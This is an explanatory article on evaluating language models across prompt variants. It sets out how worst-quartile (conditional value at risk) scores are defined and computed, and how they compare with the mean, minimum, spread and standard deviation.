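# Worst-quartile scores and averages in testing language models across prompt variants

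## Prompt variants and the average score

To compute a worst-quartile score, testers give a language model the same test questions in many wordings and layouts, then average its accuracy over the lowest-scoring quarter of these variants. Most published results are instead the accuracy under a single variant or the average over all the variants tried.

A language model is a program that takes in a text, called the prompt, and produces a text in reply. Researchers test language models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known correct answers. Each question and its answer form an item. MMLU, for instance, consists of multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects, and GSM8K consists of school-level arithmetic word problems. Accuracy is the share of items that the model answers correctly. *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US National Institute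 of Standards and Technology (NIST), distinguishes between accuracy as a description of performance on exactly the questions in the benchmark and accuracy as an estimate for the larger population of similar questions.

Testers usually put a question inside a prompt template before sending it to the model. *State of What Art?* (Mizrahi, Kaplan and colleagues, 2024) defines a template as a string with placeholders for the test material. The template supplies the instruction, the labels ("Question:", "Answer:") and the layout, and the tester fills in each item. Mizrahi and colleagues found that MMLU and two other widely used collections, BIG-bench and HELM, had a single template for each task and used it for every model. The developers of GPT-4, PaLM and Gemini did not disclose their templates.

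A prompt variant is one of several wordings, layouts or orderings of a prompt with which the tester intends to ask the same thing.

### Kinds of variant

Here is one multiple-choice item in an original form and four variants of it. A slash marks a line break.

| Variant | Prompt |
|---|---|
| Original | Answer with one letter. / Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature? / (A) iron (B) mercury (C) copper (D) zinc / Answer: |
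| Paraphrase | Pick the correct option and give its letter. / Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature? / (A) iron (B) mercury (C) copper (D) zinc / Answer: |
| Changed layout | Answer with one letter. / QUESTION - Which metal is liquid at room temperature? / A. iron; B. mercury; C. copper; D. zinc / ANSWER - |
| Instruction moved | Question: Which metal is liquid at room temperature? / (A) iron (B) mercury (C) copper (D) zinc / Answer with one letter. / Answer: |
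| Typing errors | Answer with one letter. / Question: Which metal is liqiud at room temperayure? / (A) iron (B) mercury (C) copper (D) zinc / Answer: |

All four changes should preserve the meaning, but some are more certain to do so than others. Changing the layout is the safest because it keeps the words the same and alters only capitals, punctuation, spacing and option labels.

A paraphrase replaces the words themselves, so someone has to check it. Mizrahi and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-3.5-Turbo to rewrite the instructions of two benchmarks. An annotator accepted 90% of the paraphrases for LMentry, a set of simple word tasks, and about 84% for BIG-bench Hard, a set of harder reasoning tasks. Even a paraphrase that every reader accepts can change the score. In *When Verifiable Counts Depend on Wording*, Zhan, Hu and colleagues (2026) told models how many words an answer must have. One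 wording was "Answer using exactly N words" and another was "Your answer should have no length other than N words". All five human annotators took both to demand exactly N words. Across eleven models, the share of answers with the right length was about 12 percentage points lower under the second wording.

A prompt variant can move the instruction without changing any words. In *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses*, Karmakar and Chatterjee (2026) tested this on five small models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, most of them from an earlier generation. They put the instruction and the list of permitted labels before the text and asked for the answer after it, whereas their other variants kept the instruction next to the question. On two benchmarks of short-text classification, accuracy fell for every model, by 6 to 47 points. Meta's Llama-3.2-3B had the correct topic for 75% of news items before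 the move and 28% after it. On two benchmarks of reasoning questions, the changes ranged from a 6-point drop to a 4-point gain. Karmakar and Chatterjee suggest, without having tested it, that a single sentence separated from its instruction could be either something to classify or something to continue, while a longer question makes the task clearer on its own.

A prompt with typing errors counts as the same question only because a reader can still recover the words. *Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) requires that the correct answer stay the same and that no information needed for it be lost. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) altered one character in a tenth of the words, either by substituting a neighbouring key or by swapping two adjacent letters. On GSM8K, the accuracy of Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model from Alibaba,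 fell from 84.5% to 70.6% with wrong keys and to 56.9% with swapped letters. Adding fillers such as "um" left it at 84.0%, so the extra length of a prompt is unlikely to explain the drop. Zhu and colleagues' explanation is that models read text in chunks called tokens, and a misspelling breaks a familiar word into rare ones. The failures on GSM8K mainly involved numbers. This kind of variant therefore needs care, because a typo in a numeral, unlike one in an ordinary word, can change the problem itself.

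Some studies also include variants that change more than the wording. Two of the five variants in Karmakar and Chatterjee add three solved examples to the prompt or, on reasoning tasks, ask the model to reason step by step. Solved examples give the model extra information, and a request for reasoning changes what it has to produce. A difference in accuracy under such a variant therefore combines the effects of wording and task set-up.

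### From answers to scores

A test of several models under several variants yields a three-way table: models by variants by items. Each cell holds a 1 for a correct answer and a 0 for a wrong one. With 10 models, 5 variants and 500 items, the size of the main comparison by Karmakar and Chatterjee on each benchmark, the table has 25,000 cells. For a single model and only five items, an invented slice of such a table might look like this:

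| Variant | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 | Variant accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Paraphrase | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Changed layout | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Instruction moved | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.4 |
| Typing errors | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.6 |

Let K be the number of variants and N the number of items, and let $y_{ij}$ be the cell for variant i and item j. The variant accuracy is the average along one row:

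$$S_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} y_{ij}$$

Three summaries of the K variant accuracies recur throughout the literature:

$$\text{mean accuracy} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K} S_i$$

$$\text{minimum} = \min_i S_i$$

$$\text{spread} = \max_i S_i - \min_i S_i$$

In the small table the mean accuracy is 0.68, the minimum 0.4 and the spread 0.4.

Averaging the cells in each row hides which items the model missed. The original and the paraphrase both score 0.8, yet the model misses item 4 under the original and item 3 under the paraphrase. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, a master's thesis at the University of Potsdam, examined four models and found that such combinations of a particular template with a particular item accounted for 54% of the variability per item on average. A single template was rarely the best or the worst for all items. Sadrieh concludes that prompt sensitivity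 is better measured item by item than by the score of the worst template. This is a fair objection to every summary built on the $S_i$, including the worst-quartile score, because variant accuracy stays the same if a new wording turns as many right answers wrong as wrong answers right. The $S_i$ still measure how much a tester or a user stands to lose overall by settling on one wording.

The mean, minimum and spread also depend on which variants the tester includes. Zhan and colleagues ran two sets of six wordings of the exact-length instruction on the same tasks, and their main results cover the same eleven models. The first set contained the plain instruction and five ways of telling the model to avoid or exclude other lengths. The shares of answers with the right length, pooled over the models, were 49.2%, 36.9%, 34.0%, 27.9%, 25.2% and 18.7%, so the mean was 32.0%, the minimum 18.7% and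 the spread 30.5 points. The second set shared two wordings with the first and had four milder ones, including "Do not use more or fewer than N words". Its mean was 42.5%, its minimum 28.9% and its spread 21.2 points. An average over variants, like an average over items, describes the collection the tester chose, and it generalizes to other wordings only if that collection resembles the prompts people actually write.

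### How formatting became a measurement problem

Practitioners noticed the effect before anyone measured it systematically. In June 2023 the researcher Armen Aghajanyan reported on Twitter that an internal model gained 6 to 10 points on MMLU when the answer options were labeled "(A)" instead of "A". *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023) cited that post as anecdotal evidence and measured how much layout alone could change a score.

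Sclar and colleagues wrote a small grammar of prompt formats. A field consists of a descriptor such as "Passage", a separator such as a colon, and a slot for the text. Rules join fields and number the options in a list. Two formats count as equivalent if they have the same structure and descriptors, so they can differ only in capitalization, separators, spacing and numbering style. The researchers then drew 10 equivalent formats for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks and tested models of the time, including Meta's Llama 2 family.

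The median spread in accuracy across prompt formats was 7.5 points, but it reached 76 points for the Llama 2 model with 13 billion parameters. One task was to sort short passages by the kind of stereotype they contained. The model's accuracy was 4.3% with a colon after each of the words "passage" and "answer", and 82.6% without the colons. The effect persisted with larger models, more solved examples in the prompt, and training to follow instructions. Format also affected which model scored higher. When either the 13-billion or the 70-billion Llama 2 model led the other by at least 2 points under one format, the order reversed by at least 2 points under another format about 14% of the time.

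Testing every format on every item multiplies the number of tests by the number of formats. To avoid that, Sclar and colleagues proposed FormatSpread, an algorithm that searches only for the best and worst formats. It tries formats on small batches of items, updates its estimate of each format's accuracy, and gives further batches to the formats most likely to be the best. It uses half of the tests for this search and the other half to search for the worst format in the same way. With 320 formats and 51,200 single-item tests, FormatSpread came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the tests equally among the formats came within 4. GPT-3.5, which outsiders could use only through OpenAI's paid interface, had a median spread of 6.4 points and a maximum of 56.

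Sclar and colleagues recommended that evaluations report the range of accuracy across plausible formats instead of the result for just one. They made an exception for developers who build a product around one fixed prompt and only need that prompt to work. The effect is smaller in 2026 models, but it persists. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 lost between 5 and 15 points, averaged over four benchmarks, when Zhu and colleagues put typing errors in one word in ten.

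The spread between the best and worst scores has a weakness as a standard figure because adding formats can widen it but never narrow it. Sclar and colleagues themselves estimated that going from 10 formats to 20 would increase the spread by at least 5 points on about 17% of tasks. Two laboratories that use different numbers of variants will therefore tend to report different spreads for the same model. The minimum also tends to fall as variants are added, and it reflects only one variant's score. The mean does not drift in this way, but a few very low scores may barely affect it when K is large.

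Later, *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* (2024) introduced PromptEval, which estimates the whole distribution of a model's accuracy over 100 or more templates from a limited number of tests. The estimate includes the distribution's quantiles, the values below which a given share of the templates fall. Mizrahi and colleagues preferred to choose the summary score according to its purpose, using the best variant's score for someone building an application and the average for someone developing a model. Leaderboards and summary tables don't have room for a full distribution for every model and benchmark, so somebody still has to choose one or two numbers to represent the K scores.

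## What counts as the worst quartile

The worst-quartile score is one candidate for that job. A tester sorts a model's K variant accuracies from lowest to highest, so that $x_1 \le x_2 \le \dots \le x_K$, and averages the lowest quarter of them. When K is a multiple of four,

$$W = \frac{1}{K/4}\sum_{i=1}^{K/4} x_i$$

With eight variants, W is the average of the two lowest accuracies. The following four invented models all have a mean accuracy of 80%, but their worst-quartile scores differ:

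| Model | V1 | V2 | V3 | V4 | V5 | V6 | V7 | V8 | Mean accuracy | Worst-quartile score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 | 80 |
| B | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 60 | 40 | 80 | 50 |
| C | 40 | 60 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 90 | 80 | 50 |
| D | 84 | 84 | 84 | 84 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 76 | 80 | 76 |

B and C each have 40 and 60 as their two lowest accuracies, which average to 50. B's are on the last two variants and C's are on the first two, but both models get the same score because the tester picks the worst quarter separately for each model (the own quartile). A shared quartile, which uses the same two variants for all four models, would give B, C and D different scores.

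### Cut-off, minimum, spread and standard deviation

Several more familiar statistics also describe low or uneven scores. For the same four models they are:

| Model | Worst-quartile score | First-quartile value | Minimum | Spread | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 80 | 80 | 0 | 0 |
| B and C | 50 | 60 | 40 | 50 | 18 |
| D | 76 | 76 | 76 | 8 | 4 |

The first-quartile value is a cut-off. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* defines it as the lowest accuracy that at least a quarter of the variants score at or below, which gives 60 for B. Other rules are just as defensible, since any number between 60 and 90 separates B's two worst variants from the other six. Software that interpolates between neighbouring values can return 82.5, which is higher than B's mean accuracy. The average of B's two lowest accuracies is 50 under any of these rules.

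The cut-off also doesn't depend on how low the scores below it are. If B's worst accuracy fell from 40 to 0, its first-quartile value would stay at 60 while its worst-quartile score would drop to 30. Whether that is a defect depends on the data. Sarykalin, Serraino and Uryasev (2008), in *Value-at-Risk vs. Conditional Value-at-Risk in Risk Management and Optimization*, point out that a cut-off is statistically more stable than an average of the tail, and that ignoring extreme values can help when they are poorly estimated. In prompt testing, a template with a technical fault might score 0 for reasons unrelated to the model. That 0 would be averaged into the worst-quartile score but would barely change the first-quartile value.

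The minimum depends only on the lowest accuracy. If B's second-lowest accuracy fell from 60 to 40, the minimum would stay at 40 while the worst-quartile score would fall from 50 to 40.

Spread and standard deviation measure how much scores vary, not how high they are. A model that is right 20% of the time under every prompt has a spread and standard deviation of zero and a worst-quartile score of 20. The two statistics also don't distinguish unusually bad prompts from unusually good ones. Suppose one model scores 75 under six variants, then 90 and 100, and another scores 85 under six, then 70 and 60. Both have a mean of 80, a spread of 25 and a standard deviation of 9, but their worst-quartile scores are 75 and 65. Sarykalin and colleagues make the same distinction in finance between measures of risk, which compare outcomes with zero, and measures of deviation, which describe how wide a distribution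 is. A tester who wants to measure variation only on the low side can subtract the worst-quartile score from the mean, which gives 0 for A, 30 for B and C, and 4 for D.

### Conditional value at risk

The worst-quartile score is the conditional value at risk (CVaR), also called expected shortfall, at the 25% level. Both names come from finance, where the older measure was value at risk, a cut-off like the first-quartile value. A portfolio's value at risk at the 95% level, for example, is the smallest amount that its loss has a 95% probability of not exceeding. Rockafellar and Uryasev (1999), in *Optimization of Conditional Value-at-Risk*, proposed choosing portfolios by the average of the losses beyond that amount. They noted that insurers were already starting to use such averages and that similar measures had appeared earlier in mathematical programming.

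In *Expected Shortfall*, Acerbi and Tasche (2001) distinguish value at risk, which is the minimum loss in, say, the worst 5% of cases, from expected shortfall, which is the average loss in those cases. They estimate expected shortfall from a sample by sorting the outcomes and averaging the lowest share, the same method used above for prompt variants.

To write this as a formula, let X be the accuracy under a variant drawn at random, with all K variants equally likely, and let q(u) be the lowest accuracy that at least a share u of the variants fall at or below. Then

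$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}(X) = \frac{1}{0.25}\int_0^{0.25} q(u)\,du$$

The function q is a staircase with K steps of equal width. For B, it equals 40 up to u = 1/8 and 60 from there to u = 2/8, so the integral is 40/8 + 60/8 = 12.5, and dividing by 0.25 gives 50. A tester can use the same formula to average the lowest quarter of an estimated accuracy distribution, such as the one PromptEval produces, so the score does not require a complete test of every variant.

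Rockafellar and Uryasev also showed that CVaR is the solution of an optimization problem. For accuracies, where low is bad, it takes this form:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}(X) = \max_{\eta}\left\{\eta - \frac{1}{0.25}\cdot\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\max(\eta - x_i,\,0)\right\}$$

Here η is a trial cut-off, and the sum is the total amount by which the variants fall short of it. With η = 60, only B's worst variant falls short, by 20 points. The average shortfall over eight variants is 2.5, four times that is 10, and 60 − 10 = 50. Any η between 60 and 90 gives the same result, so the ambiguity of the cut-off does not affect the score. The formula is mainly useful to people trying to improve the score, because they can adjust η together with a portfolio or a model. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses it to train language models.

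Another common definition of CVaR, which Liu and colleagues also give, is the average of all outcomes at or below the cut-off. It is correct when outcomes vary continuously, but it can fail when several variants have the same accuracy. Take the accuracies 40, 60, 60, 60 and four times 90. The lowest two average 50. The cut-off is 60, however, and four variants lie at or below it, with an average of 55. That average covers half of the variants instead of a quarter. Ties are common when a benchmark has few items, since 20 items allow only 21 different accuracies. Rockafellar and Uryasev avoided the problem in 1999 by assuming a continuous distribution and left the other case to a later paper. *Conditional value-at-risk for general loss distributions* extended the measure to distributions built from scenarios and finite samples. In *On the coherence of Expected Shortfall* (Acerbi and Tasche,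 2002), the solution is to subtract the part of the tail that exceeds the chosen share:

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_{0.25}(X) = \frac{1}{0.25}\Big(E\big[X\,\mathbf{1}\{X\le q\}\big] - q\,\big(P[X\le q]-0.25\big)\Big), \qquad q = q(0.25)$$

In the example, four of the eight variants score 60 or lower. Their scores total 220, so they contribute 220/8 = 27.5 to the expectation. These four are half of the variants, and the worst quartile covers only a quarter, so the excess quarter at 60 is subtracted, which is 0.25 × 60 = 15. Dividing the remaining 12.5 by 0.25 gives a worst-quartile average of 50.

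Finance moved towards CVaR largely because value at risk can make a combination of two portfolios look riskier than the two separately. The first-quartile value can have the same problem with test scores. Suppose a model is tested on two benchmarks under the same eight variants. It scores 0 under V1 and 80 under the rest on the first benchmark, and 0 under V2 and 80 under the rest on the second. Its first-quartile value is 80 on each benchmark. If the tester averages the two benchmarks variant by variant, V1 and V2 both score 40, and the first-quartile value falls to 40. The worst-quartile score is 40 both on each benchmark and for the combination.

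The worst-quartile score of a combination of benchmarks can be higher than the average of their separate worst-quartile scores, but never lower. The quarter of variants that is worst for the combination may not be the worst quarter for each benchmark, and no quarter can score below a benchmark's own worst one. Acerbi and Tasche's proof for portfolios uses the same observation. An evaluator who combines benchmarks before taking the worst quarter will therefore tend to report a higher score than one who takes the worst quarter of each benchmark first.

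Bank regulators later adopted the measure. In its revised market risk rules, the Basel Committee (2016), which sets international standards for banking supervision, replaced value at risk with expected shortfall to capture "tail risk". Its *Internal models approach*, in the version effective since January 2023, requires banks that use their own risk models to compute expected shortfall daily at the 97.5th percentile, which is the average over the worst 2.5% of outcomes.

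A quarter is ten times as large a share as 2.5%, and there is no mathematical reason to choose exactly a quarter. Testers use such a wide tail because prompt tests have few variants. With 20 variants, the worst 2.5% is half of one variant, so its average is just the minimum score. As the share grows to 100%, CVaR becomes the mean, so the worst-quarter average lies between the minimum and the mean, which testers already use.

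CVaR levels can be confusing because some authors label them by the share of outcomes in the tail and others by the share outside it. Rockafellar and Uryasev, who work with losses, use levels of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 for the worst 10%, 5% and 1%, so their level for the worst quarter is 0.75.

### When K is not a multiple of four

In many tests, the number of prompt variants doesn't divide evenly by four. Karmakar and Chatterjee use five variants, so a quarter is 1.25. SCORE, an evaluation method described in *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), uses ten prompts per question, so a quarter is 2.5. *MMLU-Pro* (2024) uses 24 prompts, so the worst quarter would be six. Both SCORE and *MMLU-Pro* report the range of scores instead of a worst-quartile score.

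For K = 5 there are three possible rules. Rounding down leaves one variant, and the worst-quartile score is then the minimum, $x_1$. Rounding up takes two variants and gives $(x_1+x_2)/2$. Fractional weighting counts the lowest variant in full and a quarter of the next:

$$W = \frac{x_1 + 0.25\,x_2}{1.25} = 0.8\,x_1 + 0.2\,x_2$$

The table of answers in the previous section had variant accuracies of 0.4, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.8. Rounding down gives a worst-quartile score of 0.40, rounding up gives 0.50, and fractional weighting gives 0.44.

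For any K, let m be K/4 rounded down and r the remainder, K/4 − m. The fractional rule is then

$$W = \frac{x_1 + \dots + x_m + r\,x_{m+1}}{K/4}$$

The integral for CVaR gives exactly this result. Sarykalin and colleagues give a similar example with six equally likely losses and a tail of 5/12, which covers two and a half losses. The two largest losses each get a weight of 2/5, and the third largest gets 1/5.

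The choice of rule matters most when K is small. In the next table, the model scores 40 and 60 under two variants and 90 under all the others, and each row adds one variant. The scores in the table rise because the two low-scoring variants make up a smaller share of all variants.

| K | K/4 | Rounding down | Rounding up | Fractional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.25 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 44.0 |
| 6 | 1.5 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 46.7 |
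| 7 | 1.75 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 48.6 |
| 8 | 2 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| 9 | 2.25 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 54.4 |
| 10 | 2.5 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 58.0 |
| 11 | 2.75 | 50.0 | 63.3 | 60.9 |
| 12 | 3 | 63.3 | 63.3 | 63.3 |

With rounding down, the eighth variant raises the score by 10 points and the next three don't change it. With rounding up, the ninth variant adds more than 13 points. The fractional score never moves by more than 4.4 points from one row to the next. It always covers exactly a quarter of the variants, whereas at K = 5 rounding down covers 20% and rounding up covers 40%. Two laboratories that test the same model with the same five prompts can report "worst quartiles" 10 points apart if they round differently.

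Fractional weighting also depends only on the distribution of accuracies. If a tester lists each of the five prompts twice, K becomes 10 and the fractional score stays at 44. The score calculated by rounding up falls from 50 to 46.7, although the model and the prompts are the same.

The rounding rules are easier to explain than fractional weighting, and they produce a list of whole variants that a reader can look up. For large K the choice hardly matters. Acerbi and Tasche round down for samples and note that any other rounding would work as well when the sample is large. For a handful of prompts, fractional weighting is the better default, though neither method is needed if the number of variants is divisible by four.

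When there are very few variants, the worst quartile is small under any rule. At K = 5, the fractional score puts 80% of its weight on the single worst prompt, and at K = 4 or below it is the minimum. Rounding down leaves no scores to average when K is below 4. Karmakar and Chatterjee report spreads for only four of their five variants, because they traced the fifth's low scores on one benchmark to their own scoring program. Over those four, Llama-3.2-3B's worst-quartile score on news topics would be the 28% it reached with the instruction moved.

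### A quartile of what

"Worst quartile" is incomplete until the tester says what the quarter is a quarter of. A table of models, variants and items allows at least five choices:

| The quarter consists of | Result for models A to D | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Variants, chosen for each model (own quartile) | 80, 50, 50 and 76 | How accurate is this model with the prompts that suit it least? |
| Variants, chosen once for all models (shared quartile) | One pair of variants for everyone | How accurate is each model with the prompts that are hardest for the group? |
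| Wordings, chosen for each item | Requires the answers to single items | How accurate is this model if every question arrives in wordings that suit it badly? |
| Models | Under V8: 40, from B | How accurate are the weakest models? |
| Model-and-variant cells | 63 | How accurate are the worst pairings of a model with a prompt? |

The own quartile is the plain meaning of "worst-quartile score" when a developer or a user wants to know about one model.

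Choosing the wordings separately for each item is a much harsher test. *On the Worst Prompt Performance of Large Language Models* (Cao, Cai and colleagues, 2024) used a similar method, but took the single worst wording of each request instead of the worst quarter. GPT-4 wrote ten paraphrases of each request in a small benchmark of user requests, and people corrected them, so each request had eleven wordings. Another model estimated how likely each answer was to beat a reference answer. The researchers took the worst, best and average result for each request, then averaged each of these over all requests. Llama-2-70B-chat scored 29.2% on average, 9.4% with the worst wordings and 54.9% with the best.

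The worst wording differed from request to request, so no single prompt template produced that 9.4%. Cao and colleagues regard this as realistic because people who type their own requests do not put a fixed instruction in front of a changing input, so there is no common template to choose.

The two approaches can give very different scores. Suppose a model answers four items under four variants, and each variant makes it miss a different item. Its accuracy is 75% under every variant, so its own-quartile score is also 75%. But the model misses each item under one wording, so its score with the worst wording of each item is 0. Sadrieh proves that the gap between the best and worst template over a whole dataset never exceeds the average gap within single items. The two gaps are equal only if the same templates are best and worst for every item. Choosing the worst quarter of wordings item by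 item can likewise lower the score but never raise it, by the argument about combined benchmarks with each item treated as a benchmark.

When answers are simply right or wrong, the item-by-item score gives the model credit for an item only if the model answers it correctly under more than three quarters of the variants. With eight variants, an item that the model misses once counts as half right, and an item that it misses twice or more counts as wrong.

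The worst quartile of models describes the field rather than any one system. It may interest someone who must plan for the weakest products on the market, but it reveals little about prompt sensitivity, because a model that scores poorly under every wording will also be in it.

Pooling all model-and-variant cells has a related weakness, because a model that scores equally badly under every variant can dominate a figure meant to describe bad prompts. The four invented models have 32 cells, and the lowest eight are the two bad scores of B, the two bad scores of C and the four 76s of D, which average 63. If a fifth model scores 30 under every variant, the lowest ten of the 40 cells are its eight scores and the two 40s, and the average falls to 32.

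*Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior* (2026) describes the same effect in training. Its method splits each prompt into tokens in several different ways, called encodings, and concentrates on the worst of them. Without a correction called centering, a single threshold across all prompts and encodings selects whole prompts instead of the worst encodings of each prompt.

Other studies use the same formula but average the worst results over something other than prompt variants. Liu and colleagues train on the worst share of several responses to the same prompt, which differ because the model picks its words partly at random. Averaging the lowest quarter of data groups, such as school subjects or languages, measures how uneven a model's knowledge is.

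### Which end is the worst

When the score is the rate of harmful answers, higher is worse, so the worst quartile is the highest quarter of the scores. Suppose a model gives harmful answers to 1% of requests under each of six variants, 10% under a seventh and 20% under an eighth. The worst-quartile rate is the average of the two highest, 15%. A program written for accuracies would average the two lowest and report 1%, which is the best-quartile rate. To avoid this, the tester can sort the rates from highest to lowest or first convert them to rates of harmless answers. After conversion, the two lowest scores are 90% and 80%, and their average of 85% corresponds to a harmful rate of 15%.

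*Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) treats the upper end of the scores as the worst. Models continued a large set of prompts, a classifier rated the toxicity of the continuations, and Zhou reports the average of the scores above the 90th percentile as a measure of the worst tenth. In a pilot run with 2,000 prompts, the continuations of Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, had a mean toxicity of 0.0027 on a scale from 0 to 1, while the worst tenth averaged 0.021. Because the prompts were not variants of one prompt, the worst tenth reflects what the prompts were about as well as how the model responded to them.

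The worst quartile of refusal rates is the lowest quarter when the requests are dangerous, since the model should refuse them, and the highest quarter when they are harmless. An evaluation that covers both kinds of request needs to find the worst quartile separately for each.

Tests of dangerous abilities are a special case because the tester wants to know what the model can do for a person who looks for a wording that works. The items might be questions about making a weapon, and a correct answer is evidence that the model could help someone make one. *Efficient multi-prompt evaluation of LLMs* makes a similar distinction for ordinary uses, treating the 5% quantile of the accuracies as the low end for a user unfamiliar with prompting and the 95% quantile as what an expert prompt writer could achieve.

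Suppose a model answers 10% of the dangerous questions correctly under six prompt variants, 50% under a seventh and 70% under an eighth. The lowest quarter averages 10%, which makes the model look incapable, and the mean is 22.5%. The highest quarter averages 60%, which is much closer to what a determined user would get. Such a user could keep the best wording, which is a reason to report the maximum of 70% as well. However, the maximum tends to rise as testers add prompts, partly through luck, and even a long list of prompts may lack the wording that an attacker would eventually find.

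## What an average can hide

A person who asks a language model a question uses one wording. If the model fails mainly under a few wordings, the people who use them get poor answers even though the mean accuracy over all variants is high. The same number of failures gives the same mean whether they are concentrated in a few variants or spread evenly over all of them. Readers who want to know how much an unlucky wording can lower accuracy therefore need a score for the weakest variants, such as the worst-quartile score, as well as the mean.

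The claim about the mean is simple arithmetic. Whether people keep using one wording depends on how they use the model, and whether failures cluster depends on the model and the test.

### Who stays with one wording

Suppose eight companies each build a product on the invented model B, which scores 90% under six prompt variants, 60% under a seventh and 40% under an eighth. Each company uses a different variant and sends the model 1,000 customer questions. Together they get 1,600 wrong answers out of 8,000, which is the 20% that a mean accuracy of 80% implies, but two of the companies get 1,000 of those wrong answers between them. Model D, which scores 84% under half of the variants and 76% under the other half, also produces 1,600 wrong answers, but no company gets more than 240 of them.

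The worst-quartile score is less useful to a company with a fixed prompt template than to evaluators who publish results for readers whose prompts they will never see. Faghih, Cheng and colleagues (2026) note in *Same Question, Different Answers* that users phrase the same intent in different ways, and argue that a model should give all of them equivalent answers.

An average hides less for someone who chats with a model and types a new sentence each time. Over a month they try many wordings, and their share of right answers moves towards the mean. Habits are an exception, because someone who makes many typing errors probably makes them every day. A chat user can also rephrase a question after a poor answer, but only if they notice that the answer is poor.

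If all the variants are equally likely, even a user with one fixed wording has an expected accuracy equal to the mean, not the worst-quartile score. That user has a one-in-four chance of landing in the worst quarter. The worst-quartile score is the expected accuracy for the unluckiest quarter of users, and only if the tester's variants are about as common in real use as in the test.

### How low the worst quarter can go

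Take a model that answers four items under four variants and gets four of the 16 answers wrong. The wrong answers can fall in very different places:

| Where the four wrong answers are | Variant accuracies | Mean accuracy | Worst-quartile score | Brittleness score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All under one variant | 100, 100, 100, 0 | 75 | 0 | 100 |
| One under each variant, on different items | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | 100 |
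| All on one item | 75, 75, 75, 75 | 75 | 75 | 0 |

The mean is 75% in every row. The worst-quartile score drops to 0 when one variant collects all the failures.

The last column is the brittleness score from *Brittlebench*. Romanou and colleagues split the variance of right and wrong answers into a part between items, because some items are harder than others, and a part within items, because a model may get the same item right under one variant and wrong under another. The brittleness score is the share within items. It was roughly half for most of the open-weight models they tested and above a quarter for the commercial ones. These shares are large, but they don't show whether failures are concentrated in a few wordings, since the score is 100% in both of the first two rows. The shares may also include some chance variation between runs, because the researchers ran each prompt once.

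The mean does set a limit on how low the worst quarter can be. Let M be the mean accuracy and W the worst-quartile score, both on a scale from 0 to 1, and let U be the average over the other three quarters of the variants. Then

$$M = \tfrac{1}{4}W + \tfrac{3}{4}U$$

No accuracy can exceed 1, so U is at most 1, and therefore

$$W = 4M - 3U \;\ge\; 4M - 3$$

W also can't be negative, and it can't exceed M because it averages the lowest scores. Together these limits give

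$$\max(0,\ 4M-3)\ \le\ W\ \le\ M$$

| Mean accuracy | Lowest possible worst-quartile score | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.99 |
| 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 0.75 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.60 | 0 | 0.60 |

A model with a mean score of 0.80 can have a worst-quartile score anywhere from 0.20 to 0.80. The worst-quartile score is 0.20 when the model is perfect under three quarters of the variants and makes all its mistakes under the rest.

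Equivalently, the error rate in the worst quarter of prompt variants is at most four times the average error rate. A model that is wrong 1% of the time on average is wrong at most 4% of the time in its worst quarter, so the worst-quartile score adds little on a benchmark that the model has nearly solved. The gap between the average and the worst-quartile score can be largest when the average is 0.75.

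These limits assume that the tester weights a fractional variant as the previous section describes, so that W covers exactly a quarter of the variants. The minimum has a much looser limit, and with K variants it can be as low as K·M − (K − 1), or 0 if that is negative. A model with a mean of 0.95 over 20 variants could score 0 under one of them and 1 under the other 19. Its worst-quartile score would be 0.80, the average of one 0 and four 1s.

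Many studies publish the spread or the standard deviation with the mean, and either one narrows the range further. M − W is three quarters of U − W, which can't exceed the spread, so the worst-quartile score is at most three quarters of the spread below the mean. It is also at most √3, or about 1.73, standard deviations below the mean. To see why, let a be the gap M − W. The worst quarter averages a below the mean and the other three quarters average a/3 above it, so the variance is at least a²/4 + (3/4)(a/3)² = a²/3. For model B, with a spread of 50 points and a standard deviation of 18, the limits are 37.5 and about 31 points, and the actual gap is 30.

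### Why single answers are not enough

If a tester takes the worst quarter of the individual answers, each scored 1 or 0, instead of the worst quarter of the variant accuracies, the result adds no information beyond the mean. Suppose a model gets 900 of 1,000 answers right. The worst 250 answers consist of all 100 wrong ones and 150 right ones, so they average 0.60, which is 4 × 0.90 − 3. Every model with 900 right answers gets the same 0.60, wherever its mistakes fall.

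In general, if at least 75% of the answers are right, the worst quarter contains every wrong answer. The wrong answers are a share 1 − M of the total, which is 4(1 − M) of the worst quarter, so

$$W = 1 - 4(1 - M) = 4M - 3$$

If fewer than 75% of the answers are right, the worst quarter is all wrong answers and W is 0. Ranking models by W would give the same order as ranking them by mean, except that all models with means below 75% would tie at zero.

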